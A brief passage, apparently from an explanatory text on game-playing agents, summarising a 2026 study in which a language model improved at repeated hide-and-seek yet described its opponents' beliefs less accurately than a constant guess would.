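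Agents can also play well without accurate beliefs about their opponents. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a language model to play repeated hide-and-seek against opponents whose beliefs the researchers could calculate exactly. The model's play improved, but when asked what its opponent believed, it gave answers that were less accurate than a constant guess.
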